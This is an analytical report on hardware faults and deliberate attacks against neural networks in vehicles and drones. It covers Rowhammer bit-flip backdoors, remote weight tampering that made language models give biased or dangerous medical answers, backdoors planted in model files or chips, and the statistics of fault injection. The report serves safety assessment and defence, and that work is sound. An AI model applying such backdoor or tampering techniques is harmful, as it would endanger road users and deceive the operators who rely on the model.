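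Planting a backdoor in a model requires more precise bit flips than collapsing its accuracy. Hammering can flip only a small share of DRAM cells. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The location of these weak cells, and whether each flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, varies from chip to chip, even among identical chips from one manufacturer. Early backdoor designs ignored these constraints. Two of them needed 84 and 12 specific flips in ResNet-20, a small classifier. If weak cells were scattered at random and the attacker could not control where the weights sat in memory, the chance that all 12 bits would fall on weak cells would be about 1 in 4 × 10³⁹.

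Hammering memory also flips bits that the attacker did not choose. One unintended flip in an exponent can ruin the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs and reveal the attack. Roy and colleagues explain that this is why a backdoor that works on one computer may fail on another, and why earlier results often reflect a single favourable case.

Their own method accounts for every bit flip that a particular memory chip will produce, including the unwanted ones. They tested it on three DDR4 chips, a type used in ordinary computers, with ResNet-20 and the larger VGG-16, both of which sort small pictures into ten classes. Close to 90% of images containing the trigger received the attacker's chosen label, and accuracy on normal images stayed above 83%. The method worked with both 8-bit integer and 32-bit floating-point weights, which makes it more relevant to vehicle accelerators than GPUHammer's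 collapse in accuracy from a single flip.

At the lower end of the "above 83%" range, a routine accuracy test would show a loss, because unmodified networks of these two types usually score over 90% on the same pictures. A developer who set a tight limit on the permitted drop might catch such a case, but only if the test ran on the deployed computer after the corruption, not on a clean copy at the factory.

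The attacker also has to know the network's parameters, run a program on the same computer, influence where the weights are stored in its memory, and map the weak cells of that particular chip beforehand. Roy and colleagues consider this realistic for cloud and edge services where one machine serves the same model for a long time. In a fleet of cars, a map made for one vehicle would be of little use for attacking another.

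### Tampering through data-centre management hardware

An attacker who can write to memory can change a model's weights directly, without physically disturbing the memory to flip bits. In October 2026 the hardware security company Eclypsium did this remotely to language models running on an NVIDIA data-centre platform, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. One model then gave a much higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. Another told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The tampering took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it.

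The attacker generally needs to be on a network that can reach either a data processing unit (a chip that handles networking and storage for a server) or a baseboard management controller (a small computer that lets administrators run a server remotely). Certain security settings also have to be off. The controllers are often poorly protected. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reports that about 51,000 devices answered an internet-wide scan for the usual management protocol, and that newly disclosed flaws left roughly one in three controllers on internal networks open to anyone, with no need to crack a password. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's own security team found 18 vulnerabilities in controller firmware and built nine working exploits.

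NVIDIA told CNN that it had reviewed "the hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry. It added that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium replied that those protections depend on how operators configure them. Two outside experts found the work credible, and one of them, Joe FitzPatrick, described the attack as fundamentally the same as others that write directly to memory. His description is consistent with NVIDIA's point that the technique is not new, but it is still a risk wherever the protections are off.

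This matters for vehicles mainly because developers train and package driving networks in data centres. Someone who altered the weights there before the developer saved and signed the final file could put the change into every vehicle that received the file. Eclypsium altered only the copy in a running server's memory, and that change would be lost at the next reload unless someone saved it.

### What transfers to vehicles and military platforms

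None of these experiments used a vehicle's driving computer or a weapon system. What follows is an inference from the conditions each attack needs.

Running code on the target is the hardest condition to meet in a private car. Manufacturers normally allow only their own signed software on the driving computer, so an attacker would first have to exploit a flaw in that software. The attacker might then have easier ways to cause a crash than flipping bits. Rowhammer is a greater concern if one chip runs both the driving network and less trusted programs, such as entertainment apps, in the same memory. Some carmakers are moving towards shared chips of this kind. An assessor should ask which programs share DRAM with the network and who wrote them.

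A military mission computer may run software from several contractors, which creates a similar problem if one of them is compromised. An enemy can also capture a drone and study it for months. This could reveal the network's parameters and help the enemy design a trigger, but the map of weak memory cells would apply only to the captured drone.

Memory type offers limited reassurance. Many embedded computers, including Tesla's 2019 computer, use LPDDR, a low-power DRAM. Teardowns of Tesla's successor to that computer have reported GDDR6, but the workstation results don't show whether those particular chips are vulnerable. *GPUHammer* notes that earlier researchers had attacked LPDDR, including through the graphics units built into ARM processors, which is closer to the layout of a typical drone or vehicle chip. It also cites laboratory tests in which LPDDR4 needed only about 4,800 accesses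 to a nearby row before a bit flipped, compared with 12,300 for the A6000's GDDR6. According to a report reposted in Slashdot's *NVIDIA Warns Its High-End GPUs May Be Vulnerable to Rowhammer Attacks*, NVIDIA's 2025 advice on ECC covers its Jetson embedded computers, which some drones use. OSG describes the 2026 guidance as covering the company's systems-on-chip as well as its graphics cards.

Other routes need no weak memory cells:

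| Route | What the attacker needs | How far it reaches | Where researchers have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program on the same computer | Running code, and usually a map of that computer's weak cells | One vehicle at a time | Workstation cards and computers with DDR4 |
| Maintenance or remote management | Write access to memory or storage | One vehicle, or all those on a compromised service | Data-centre servers |
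| Software update | Control of the model file before signing, or a vehicle that accepts unsigned files | The whole fleet | Public language models |
| Chip supply chain | A change to the chip's design or manufacture | Every vehicle with that chip | Laboratory experiments |

Maintenance equipment is a vehicle's closest equivalent to the management hardware that Eclypsium used. A workshop laptop or a depot's test set may have permission to rewrite storage, and a debugging port left active after production may allow direct writes to memory. ECC does not protect against these writes either.

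For most carmakers, updates deserve more attention than Rowhammer because one successful attack can reach many vehicles. A cryptographic signature lets the vehicle confirm that a file is the one the manufacturer released. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA that advises companies to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves, since behavioural tests cannot show that a file is the original. It also describes an experiment in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor in a language model by changing about 0.02% of its parameters. A signature would expose such a change if it were made to the file after signing, but not if it were made before signing or in memory after the vehicle's start-up check. To detect changes in memory, the vehicle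 needs to check the parameters while it runs.

A model file can pass every check even when the chip is compromised. *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a laboratory attack that splits a backdoor between the model and the chip, so that the model appears normal when tested alone. Cybersecurity rules for road vehicles require manufacturers to manage risks from suppliers, but testing the model on a developer's workstation cannot address this risk. The assessor needs test results from the chip that will go into the vehicle, and some evidence of who designed and made it. That evidence may be the hardest part to get for a defence ministry that buys commercial modules through several intermediaries.

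## Why corrupted parameters can produce normal-looking outputs

An accelerator multiplies by a corrupted weight just as it would by the correct one, whether a neutron, a defective circuit or an attacker changed the weight. Later calculations cancel some of the resulting errors, pass others on unchanged and enlarge a few. The hardest errors to assure against are large enough to change some of the network's answers but small enough that all the answers still look plausible.

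### From one wrong weight to the output

In the earlier example, bit flips turned a weight of 0.05 into −1.23 when it was stored as an 8-bit integer and into 3,276 when it was stored as a 16-bit floating-point number. Suppose this weight is in a convolutional layer, its input at one position in the picture is 0.5, and the correct total there is 0.90.

| Step | No fault | 8-bit integer | 16-bit floating point |
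|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.05 | −1.23 | 3,276 |
| Weight × input of 0.5 | 0.025 | −0.615 | 1,638 |
| Total with all the other products | 0.90 | 0.26 | 1,639 |
| After the activation function | 0.90 | 0.26 | 1,639 |
| Largest of four neighbouring values (the others are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1,639 |

If the input had been 0 instead of 0.5, all three products would have been 0 and the error would have vanished. Zero inputs are common because the usual activation function, ReLU, replaces every negative total with zero. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues note that a wrong weight in the last layer of their network does no harm wherever its input is zero. The exception is a flip that turns the weight into NaN ("not a number"), the floating-point code for an undefined result, because anything multiplied by NaN is also NaN.

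The accelerator adds each product to many others. A 3 × 3 filter over 32 input channels has 288 weights, so each output sums 288 products, and a change of 0.64 matters less in a total of 50 than in one of 0.90. But the filter uses the corrupted weight throughout one output channel, so the error recurs wherever that weight's input is not zero. The next layer mixes the channels and spreads the error to all of them.

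ReLU can mask an error only when the corrupted total is negative, because it replaces negative totals with zero. If the correct total had been −0.90, the integer flip would have lowered it to −1.54, and ReLU would have returned zero in both cases. ReLU has no upper limit, so 1,639 passes through unchanged. A flip from −0.05 to −3,276 would have driven the total far below zero. The network would have lost one feature at that position, but no huge value would have entered later layers. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same asymmetry, with sudden growth in positive parameters doing more harm unless the activation function also lets negative values through.

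Pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch. In the table it reduces the integer error from 0.64 to 0.20, because it keeps a neighbour's correct value of 0.70 instead of the corrupted one. It does not reduce an error that makes a value too large.

The effect of normalisation depends on its type. Some older classifiers adjust each value by the values around it, which pulls an outlier back towards its neighbours. Batch normalisation, which is now more common, uses a fixed mean and spread recorded during training, so a huge value stays huge. Transformers, the networks behind language models and many newer vision models, usually compute the mean and spread from the current values. If one of 768 values becomes enormous, this calculation reduces it to about 28 and squeezes the other 767 to about −0.04 each, whatever they were before. Later layers then receive numbers of ordinary size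 that carry almost none of the original information.

Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, measured how much of this masking occurs. In AlexNet with 16-bit floating-point numbers, pooling and ReLU together stopped about 84% of faults before the end of the last layer. Only about 5.5% of the faults that reached it changed the top-ranked class. The faults were momentary bit flips in the arithmetic circuits, each corrupting a single calculation. Pooling probably masks a wrong stored weight less well, because the neighbouring values depend on the same weight and can shift together.

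A classifier's final step hides small errors because it only picks the highest score. If the scores are 6.0 for "pedestrian" and 4.5 for "cyclist", an error has to close a gap of 1.5 to change the answer. Suppose the pooled value in the table, which is 0.20 too low, feeds the output directly. If the network multiplies it by 0.5 for the pedestrian score, the score falls to 5.9 and the answer stays the same. If the network instead multiplies it by 10 for a distance in metres, the planner receives a distance 2 metres too short. The first classifications to change are those where the top two scores were already close, perhaps for a distant pedestrian at dusk, so a modest error can lower accuracy on difficult scenes without affecting easy ones.

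In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the last layers of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, cannot mask an earlier error because they compute distance and speed by multiplication and addition alone. They base this on the network's design and do not measure it. In figures that Li and colleagues compiled in 2025, the probability that a momentary fault affected the output was about 0.12% and 0.09% for two driving networks, and between 0.1% and 1.6% for classifiers. These figures do not settle the matter either, because the studies behind them injected faults in different ways, and any figure for a steering angle depends on how large a deviation the experimenter counts as an error.

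### Bits, number formats and layers

The choice of number format can matter more than the choice of network. In 2025, Li and colleagues highlighted a 260-fold difference in silent corruption between two 32-bit formats, though the largest difference in the 2017 study was 240-fold. The 2025 article's summary of findings calls the two formats floating-point, but its method section and the 2017 study both list them as fixed-point, meaning that the binary point never moves. One format has 21 bits before the point and 10 after it, and the other has 5 before and 26 after. In AlexNet, 7.19% of faults changed the top class when the format had 21 bits before the point.

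The value of each bit explains the gap. The highest bit below the sign is worth 1,048,576 in the 21-bit format and 16 in the 5-bit one. In CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, a fault in that bit changed the answer 26.65% of the time in the 21-bit format and 0.22% in the 5-bit one. The 21-bit format can represent numbers up to about two million, thousands of times larger than anything these classifiers compute, so the spare range only makes errors larger. But a narrow format can cut off correct values. Those in AlexNet's first layer ran from about −692 to 663, and the 5-bit format cuts off everything beyond 32. An engineer who chooses a narrow format has to show that the network stays accurate despite this.

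A network described as "8-bit" usually contains some wider numbers. In the 8-bit version of the network that Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues tested, the biases (constants added to each total) are 32-bit integers. With a scale factor of 0.0001, for example, a flip in the bit just below the sign bit would change a bias by about 107,000. The scale factors are often floating-point numbers. An assessor should therefore ask for the format of every kind of stored parameter.

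A layer's position also affects how likely an error is to corrupt the output. Li and colleagues found the highest corruption rates in fully connected layers, where each output depends on every input. These layers come last, close to the final scores. ConvNet, a five-layer classifier, was more vulnerable than the deeper networks because it has fewer steps that could mask an error.

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues examined stored parameters, so their results are more relevant to lasting corruption. Their network labels every pixel of a road scene with one of six classes. They injected 155,000 single-bit flips into its floating-point version and counted the pixels whose class changed. The most sensitive parameters were the scale factors in batch normalisation, which were all between 0.1 and 2. Flipping the top exponent bit turned factors above 1 into NaN and increased a factor of 0.1 to about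 3 × 10³⁷.

Flipping the top exponent bit of one of the six biases in the last layer makes the network assign that bias's class to every pixel if the bias is positive, and to no pixels if it is negative. Across the six biases, the calculated share of wrong pixels ranged from 0% to 84% and averaged 37%, compared with 34% in the injections. The low shares are worrying because they can hide a serious failure. In one case, the network could no longer recognise an entire class, but only 4.4% of the pixels changed.

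The researchers also pruned the network, removing 99% of its parameters with almost no loss of accuracy. The smaller network was less robust to each bit flip because fewer of its parameters were unnecessary. But it also had a hundredth as many bits, so the number of harmful flips per hour would rise only if each flip were more than 100 times as likely to do harm.

### What one flip does to an object detector

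Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, injected random single-bit flips into three object detectors, which draw boxes around the things they recognise in an image. The detectors, YOLOv3, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, used 32-bit floating-point numbers. The researchers counted an image as silently corrupted if the number of false or missed objects changed and no NaN or infinity appeared. Flips in weights silently corrupted between 1.5% and 4.2% of images, depending on the detector and the data, about twice the rate for flips in temporary values.

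The corrupted images looked very different from one detector to another. These are averages over the images that weight flips corrupted in KITTI, a set of street scenes:

| | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| False objects added per image | 59 | 0 |
| Real objects lost | 21.7% | 29.6% |
| Share of the originally detected area lost | 2.5% | 85.8% |
| Share of the picture under false objects | 81% | 0% |
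| Average confidence, before and after | 0.52, 1.00 | 0.88, 0.89 |

YOLOv3's failures are easy to notice because boxes cover most of the road. A car that acted on them would brake hard, which is dangerous in traffic. When Faster R-CNN fails, it drops nearly a third of the objects but still detects the rest with normal confidence, so the output looks like that of a quieter street. The lost objects made up 86% of the area previously inside boxes, which suggests that many were large and therefore close.

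Average precision, the standard score for detectors, can obscure how many images a fault has corrupted. It ranks all the boxes in a test set by confidence and measures how many are right. For YOLOv3 on KITTI, it fell from 89.4% to 34.4% although only 3.2% of the images had changed, because a few images contained many false boxes with top confidence. For Faster R-CNN, it moved by less than a percentage point while 1.5% to 1.8% of the images were silently corrupted. *Global Clipper* (2024), a study of transformer-based detectors, notes that false objects with low confidence can also leave the score unchanged. A developer who reports only average precision before and after fault injection can therefore miss lost objects, and should also report how many images changed and what disappeared from them.

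### Transformers and end-to-end driving models

Large transformers tolerate most random flips in 8-bit weights, but flipping a few specific bits can ruin them. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested models that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. On one set of simulated tasks, a model with about seven billion parameters succeeded 88% of the time undamaged and 80% with 300 random flips. With three flips chosen by a search, it failed all 50 attempts.

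The model's output stage chooses each movement from 256 steps, much as a classifier chooses a class. In a related model that outputs continuous numbers, three chosen bit flips shifted the movement by about its full normal size. The rounding in a class-like output therefore gave no useful protection against chosen flips. The design of the output stage does matter, however, because models that build up each movement through ten successive corrections failed only after 100 to 300 chosen flips. Gao and colleagues changed the stored numbers in software and did not show that an attacker could produce so many precise flips in real memory.

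In simulated driving with OpenPilot, Zhao and colleagues also found that random pairs of bit flips barely changed the hazard rate, whereas pairs chosen by a search often led to hazards.

Random bit flips can still hit a critical bit. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes an experiment on OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, in which each bit had a 0.03% chance of flipping, or roughly 200,000 flips at once. In the worst trial, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, reached 6,442, whereas a healthy model of this kind scores in the tens. The researchers then replayed the flips one at a time and found single bits that could cause such a collapse alone. A test of a few thousand random single flips would probably miss all of them. For vision transformers, *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) measures how high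 the error rate at each bit position can go before accuracy falls. These per-position limits are a better guide to which bits need protection than an average over all positions.

### Why no alarm sounds

Most embedded computers have a watchdog, a timer that restarts a program when it stops responding. A wrong weight does not alter the sequence of instructions, so the network finishes processing each frame on time and the watchdog does not trigger. *VAP* (2024), a study of protection for autonomous machines, also distinguishes hangs and crashes, which a restart fixes, from silent corruption, which can cause more severe errors.

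Checks on the size of values, which a later section examines, catch the largest errors but miss those within the normal range. In AlexNet with 16-bit floating-point numbers, Li and colleagues found that 80% of the wrong values that changed the answer lay outside the range recorded without faults, and the other 20% lay inside it. NaN and infinity are the most obvious symptoms of corruption, but Gao and colleagues point out that no flip in an 8-bit weight can directly produce either. In the 16-bit version of their model, ten or more random flips did produce NaN.

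A network's confidence cannot be relied on to reveal corruption, because the network calculates it from the same corrupted values as the answer. Many classifiers convert scores into confidences with a function called softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the top class a confidence of 67%. If a corrupted scale factor multiplies all three scores by ten, that confidence rises to 99.995%. YOLOv3's jump from 0.52 to 1.00 has a similar cause, because its confidence formula turns any very large score into 1. A rule that hands control to a backup when confidence is low would not trigger in these cases.

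Later frames tend to repeat the error because they all use the same wrong weight, and tracking software accepts an object that persists. Qutub and colleagues fixed single bits of YOLOv3 at 1 while it processed 126 consecutive frames of street video. They counted a false object as persistent if it filled the same area in at least 10 of 15 frames (half a second). About 3% of the faults in weights produced a persistent false object. Almost all the harm came from faults in the top exponent bit, 96% of which produced persistent false objects, covering more than 81% of the picture on average. Persistently missing objects were much rarer.

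The vehicle's own warnings may also depend on the corrupted network. Zhao and colleagues report delayed or missing hazard warnings in OpenPilot, which uses the same estimates of distance and speed for its warnings as for steering and braking. If the network overestimates the distance to the car ahead, the warning software can work correctly and still miss the danger.

All these checks test whether an output is plausible, because the vehicle has no correct answer to compare it with. In test-track recordings, somebody has already marked every pedestrian, but no such record exists on the road. An output showing an empty crossing therefore looks the same whether the crossing is really empty or the network has missed the person on it.

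### Would another sensor or a human notice?

Whether radar or LiDAR (a laser scanner) would expose a faulty camera network depends on where the system combines the sensors. Many recent designs merge camera and LiDAR features into one bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings as seen from above, and a single network then detects objects in it. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) uses a small matrix calculation to show why this leaves little independence between the sensors. Each merged feature is a weighted sum of camera and LiDAR features, so one bad camera feature affects every merged feature unless its weight in the sum is zero. The study is about manipulated images, but the calculation is the same when a corrupted parameter produces the bad feature.

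Tests with missing sensors show how much networks that merge camera and LiDAR data can depend on one sensor. In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), the detector BEVFusion scored 0.685 for average precision with both sensors and 0.079 without LiDAR. A version designed for cameras alone scored 0.356, so the merged network used a working camera much less effectively. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) report that baseline detectors' scores fell to zero without LiDAR. Their own design, which trains a separate visual path as a fallback, recovered to as much as 34.7 out of 100. These tests removed sensors, so applying the results to corrupted weights is an inference. If the corrupted weight is in a layer after the merger, neither sensor can compensate, because data from both passes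 through that weight.

Separate networks for each sensor, with separate copies of their parameters, provide a check on one another. When the camera network reports an empty lane and the radar reports an object, the software can record the conflict. It must still select which output to use, and ordinary conflicts, such as radar echoes from a metal sign, are frequent enough that designers set the software to dismiss many of them. Successful fusion can also conceal the fault. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) observes that fusion methods mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. A car may therefore drive normally for weeks with one of its two sources unreliable, then fail when the other performs poorly. A safety case that counts fusion as a safeguard needs evidence that the system reports persistent disagreement between sources as well as evidence that it can keep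 driving despite the disagreement.

A human would notice boxes all over the picture, but missing objects are harder to notice. A driver watching the road can see a cyclist but won't know the car has missed the cyclist until it fails to slow down. There may be little time left by then. In the fastest group of Zhao and colleagues' simulations, which did not test a human driver, a hazard followed the fault after 1.3 seconds on average. The remote operator of a drone is probably worse placed, because an operator who sees only what the software has marked cannot see what it missed. This is an inference, since public evidence on such operators and corrupted networks is lacking.

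A driver or operator could not notice a small general decline in accuracy without counting mistakes. A network that is right 95% of the time makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 images, and one that is right 93% of the time makes 70.

### How many labelled images it takes

The count can be worked out in advance. Suppose that a network's normal accuracy *p*₀ is known, and that a tester wants to detect a fall to *p*₁ from *n* images with known correct answers. The test should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time (one-sided) and catch a real fall 80% of the time (its power). The standard approximation is

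*n* = [1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points of the normal distribution for 5% and 80%. For a fall from 95% to 93%, the bracket is 0.359 + 0.215 = 0.573. Its square is 0.329, and dividing by 0.02² gives about 820 images.

| What the tester wants to detect | Labelled images |
|---|---|
| Overall fall from 95% to 85% | about 50 |
| Overall fall from 95% to 93% | about 820 |
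| The same, with at most one false alarm in 1,000 tests | about 2,000 |
| Fall from 95% to 93% in a class seen in 1% of images, scored separately | about 82,000 |
| The same loss in that class, when the tester scores only overall accuracy | about 7.3 million |

The fourth row follows from the second, because the tester still needs 820 images containing the class and only one image in 100 contains it. In the last row, the loss lowers overall accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points. Such a class could easily be wheelchair users or emergency vehicles, so a single overall score is close to useless for finding the losses that matter most.

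Published experiments are often smaller than this. Gao and colleagues saw the score fall from 88% to 80% with 300 random flips. Establishing a drop of that size would take about 120 runs, but they measured the undamaged score over 50. On a physical robot, they recorded 14 successes in 20 attempts without flips and 16 in 20 with random flips. These results rule out a collapse, but the samples are too small to show that random flips are harmless.

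Collecting enough evidence is harder in service. At 30 frames a second, a camera records 820 images in 27 seconds, but consecutive frames are nearly identical and count as far fewer independent tests. If a car meets a new scene every ten seconds, an hour's drive supplies 360. The car in the earlier fleet example reloads its parameters at every start, so a flip in its memory would be gone before enough scenes had been collected, even if somebody labelled every one. Pooling data from the whole fleet helps when all the cars share a corrupted file, but not when one car in 100,000 has a bad weight, because data from the healthy cars hides its errors.

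A tester needs far fewer images if they compare the network's answers with its own earlier answers instead of with the correct ones. A healthy network on the same hardware should give the same answers to the same stored images every time, so one changed answer is enough to reveal a fault. If a corrupted weight changes 2% of the answers, a test on 80 stored images has an 80% chance of detecting it and needs no labels. If the fault changes 2% of the answers only in a class seen in 1% of images, the same chance of detection requires about 8,000 randomly chosen images, or 80 images of that class.

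## Measuring the effect with fault injection

Fault injection means corrupting a network on purpose and comparing its answers with its own fault-free answers to see which ones change. It is the main way to measure the share of bit flips that do harm. The earlier equation multiplies that share by how often bits flip to give the number of harmful flips per hour.

A campaign starts with a fault-free run, often called the golden run. The tester then injects a fault, repeats the run, records any difference, restores the correct value and goes on to the next fault. Beforehand, the tester must decide which faults to inject, at what level of the system, how many to try, in which driving scenarios, and what counts as harm. Published hazard rates for driving software range from 0% to 100%, largely because researchers made these decisions differently.

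### Which faults to inject

The injected fault should match a cause that the safety case must cover, allowing for any protection between that cause and the network.

| Cause | Fault to inject | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron strike on memory without ECC | One random bit flip in a stored weight | Until the computer reloads the weight |
| Neutron strike on memory with SECDED | Three or more flips in one protected word | Until the computer reloads the weight |
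| Failing memory cell | One bit stuck at 0 or at 1 | Survives a reload |
| Neutron strike on arithmetic circuits | Wrong results in one or many calculations | A moment |
| Defective arithmetic circuit | The same few bits wrong whenever the defect is active | Recurs for the life of the chip |
| Attack | Bits chosen by a search | Until a reload, or longer if the stored file is wrong |

Several driving studies inject two flips at a time because SECDED cannot correct them. For this reason, *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software* (Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues, 2024) mostly flips two bits in one weight. But SECDED detects two flips in a protected word, and *Aspis* (Schmedding, Yang and colleagues) notes that the program then stops. A simulated car that keeps driving after a double flip therefore represents a computer without working ECC. If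 ECC is on, silent corruption of stored weights starts at three flips in a word. In one comparison by Schmedding and colleagues, triple flips caused more hazards than double flips, so injecting only double flips may underestimate the hazards.

*Reliability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) modelled failing memory cells by holding single bits of weights at 0 or at 1. Every bit already has one of these two values, so half of the faults change nothing. The share of harmful faults is therefore half what it would be with bit flips in the same network, and an assessor comparing the two kinds of result has to correct for this.

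### Software, circuit simulation or a particle beam

Software injection changes a number in the program's memory. It is fast, and the tester can follow the error through every layer. Ruospo and colleagues injected about 112,000 faults into a small object detector and tested each one on seven images. At their reported 0.2 seconds per image, this would take about 44 hours on one server.

Software fault injection can only change values that a program can reach, but a neutron can also strike the circuits that schedule work inside a graphics processor and corrupt many results at once. Simulating the chip's circuits covers these parts but is very slow. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) puts the time for testing a single type of matrix multiplication this way at 480,000 hours, or 55 years. A particle beam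 exposes the whole chip to real neutrons, but the tester sees only the final output and cannot tell which circuit failed.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used a beam to check how realistic faster methods are. They ran image classifiers and object detectors on two NVIDIA data-centre cards in beams almost a billion times as intense as the natural neutron flux at sea level. Errors occurred in fewer than one run in 1,000, so two would hardly ever fall in the same run. The researchers then injected faults into the YOLOv3 detector by altering the results of individual instructions on a real card. They tried four kinds of fault, which they based on earlier circuit simulations:

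- one flipped bit in one result
- a random value in place of one result
- random values across a group of 32 threads (calculations that the card runs in step)
- zeros across such a group.

With 32-bit numbers, single bit flips affected the detector's output in 2.9% of injections, while random values across a group changed what it detected in 50.1%. Injecting a mixture of all four kinds of fault gave results close to those of the beam test, in which 27% of silent errors changed the detections.

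The paper's abstract gives the misdetection rate in the beam as 8.66 times the rate from single-bit injection, but the body of the paper calculates this factor from the mixed injections, which stand in for the beam. The factor applies only to 32-bit numbers; for 16-bit numbers it was 3.53. Single-bit injection underestimates the rate because each flip corrupts one element of a matrix, while a real neutron often corrupts a whole row or block.

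The experiments do not justify multiplying every software result by 8.66. They covered errors in the processor but not in main memory, where a single flipped bit is a reasonable model of a neutron strike. The researchers also injected faults only on video frames where the beam had already caused a detection error, which may have made the results match the beam more closely than they would on ordinary frames.

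In the beam tests on the older card, ECC reduced silent errors by 21% for the YOLOv1 detector, but the share of silent errors that changed a detection was 8% with ECC off and 61% with it on. Together, these figures would mean that ECC made these detection-changing errors six times as frequent. There is no obvious way it could do this, so somebody should repeat the measurement before a safety case relies on it. The narrower claim that ECC does not correct errors from unprotected circuits is consistent with how ECC works.

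### How many faults to inject

OpenPilot's main network, Supercombo, has 5,811,616 weights of 32 bits each in its convolution layers, so there are 185,971,712 possible single-bit flips. Schmedding and colleagues also count 5,765,123,072 double flips in which both bits belong to the same weight. They multiply each weight's 32 choices for one bit by 31 choices for the other, which counts every pair twice, since flipping bits 3 and 7 is the same fault as flipping bits 7 and 3. They likewise count each triple flip six times. Zhao and colleagues cite Schmedding and colleagues' paper for a figure of 53 billion double flips, which does not match the paper's count.

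| Flips within one weight | Published count | Distinct faults | Time to simulate one minute of driving for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 185,971,712 | 185,971,712 | 350 years |
| Two | 5,765,123,072 | 2,882,561,536 | 5,500 years |
| Three | 172,953,692,160 | 28,825,615,360 | 55,000 years |

According to Schmedding and colleagues, Baidu's Apollo driving software uses 19 networks with a total of about 74 million convolution weights, which gives 2.4 billion places where a single bit could flip.

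Testers therefore take a random sample. Ruospo and colleagues use the standard formula

*n* = *N* / [1 + *e*² × (*N* − 1) / (*t*² × *p* × (1 − *p*))]

where *N* is the number of possible faults, *e* is the margin of error, *t* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and *p* is the expected share of harmful faults. Testers who do not know *p* set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For single flips in OpenPilot and a margin of one percentage point, *t*² × *p* × (1 − *p*) is 0.9604 and

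*n* = 185,971,712 / [1 + 0.0001 × 185,971,711 / 0.9604] ≈ 9,604.

A network ten times as large would need practically the same number of injections. A margin of error of three percentage points needs only 1,067, which many studies round to 1,000. Ruospo and colleagues drew a separate sample for each layer, which required more injections but let them compare layers.

A margin of error of one percentage point is too wide to be much use when critical faults are rare. If one fault in 10,000 is critical, a sample of 9,604 will contain about one critical fault on average, and quite often none. Estimating that share to within a tenth of its value would take about 3.8 million injections.

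Finding no critical faults still provides an upper limit. If a share *q* of all faults is critical, the chance that *n* random injections miss every one is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives

*q* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 95% confidence, then, 1,000 injections without a critical result show only that fewer than 0.3% of faults are critical. In OpenPilot, that would allow for up to about 558,000 critical bits. A clean sample of 9,604 would allow for up to 58,000.

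An engineer can compare these limits with a failure budget. At the earlier rate of 4,800 FIT per megabit, each bit contributes 0.0048 FIT. Without ECC, a budget of 10 FIT would therefore allow about 2,100 critical bits, even if all of it were available for the weights. To show by random sampling that OpenPilot has no more than this, a tester would need about 270,000 injections with no critical results. At one minute per simulation, that would take one machine about six months. These numbers only indicate the scale of the task, because the flip rate is for on-chip memory and OpenPilot's weights are in DRAM.

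A tester can reduce the work by sampling unevenly. *TreeFI* (2026) uses *value-aware* sampling, which sorts the values in each layer into intervals and sets the number of injections for each interval by how common and how risky its values appear. It then corrects the final estimate to reflect how often each value occurs in fault-free runs, because injecting more faults where they do most damage would otherwise exaggerate the overall share of harmful faults.

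### What counts as harm

The simplest measure is whether the network gives a wrong answer. Jiao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *PVF*, define a parameter's Parameter Vulnerability Factor (PVF) as the probability that corrupting it will lead to an incorrect output. The "parameter" can be one weight, a layer or a larger group. The tester injects a random fault into it, runs the network on a test input and compares the output with the correct answer. After *N* repetitions with different faults and inputs,

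PVF = *D* / *N*

where *D* is the number of outputs that were right without the fault and wrong with it. Errors that the network would have made anyway do not count.

Jiao and colleagues at Meta used a million injections for each value in a network that recommends content. The layers nearest the output had a PVF of 0.4% for a single flip. For most of the large lookup tables at the input, they report less than 0.0001%, but a million injections without an error can only show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.0003%. In three of Meta's production models, they found an average PVF above 20% for the highest exponent bits in the dense layers, and close to 100% for some weights. Meta used PVF to decide which errors its own AI chip should guard against.

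PVF assumes that a fault has already occurred, so the engineer also has to consider how many bits each layer has. In LeNet, a small classifier, the first layer had the highest PVF but only 150 weights. The largest layer had 30,720 weights, so it would receive 205 times as many random flips.

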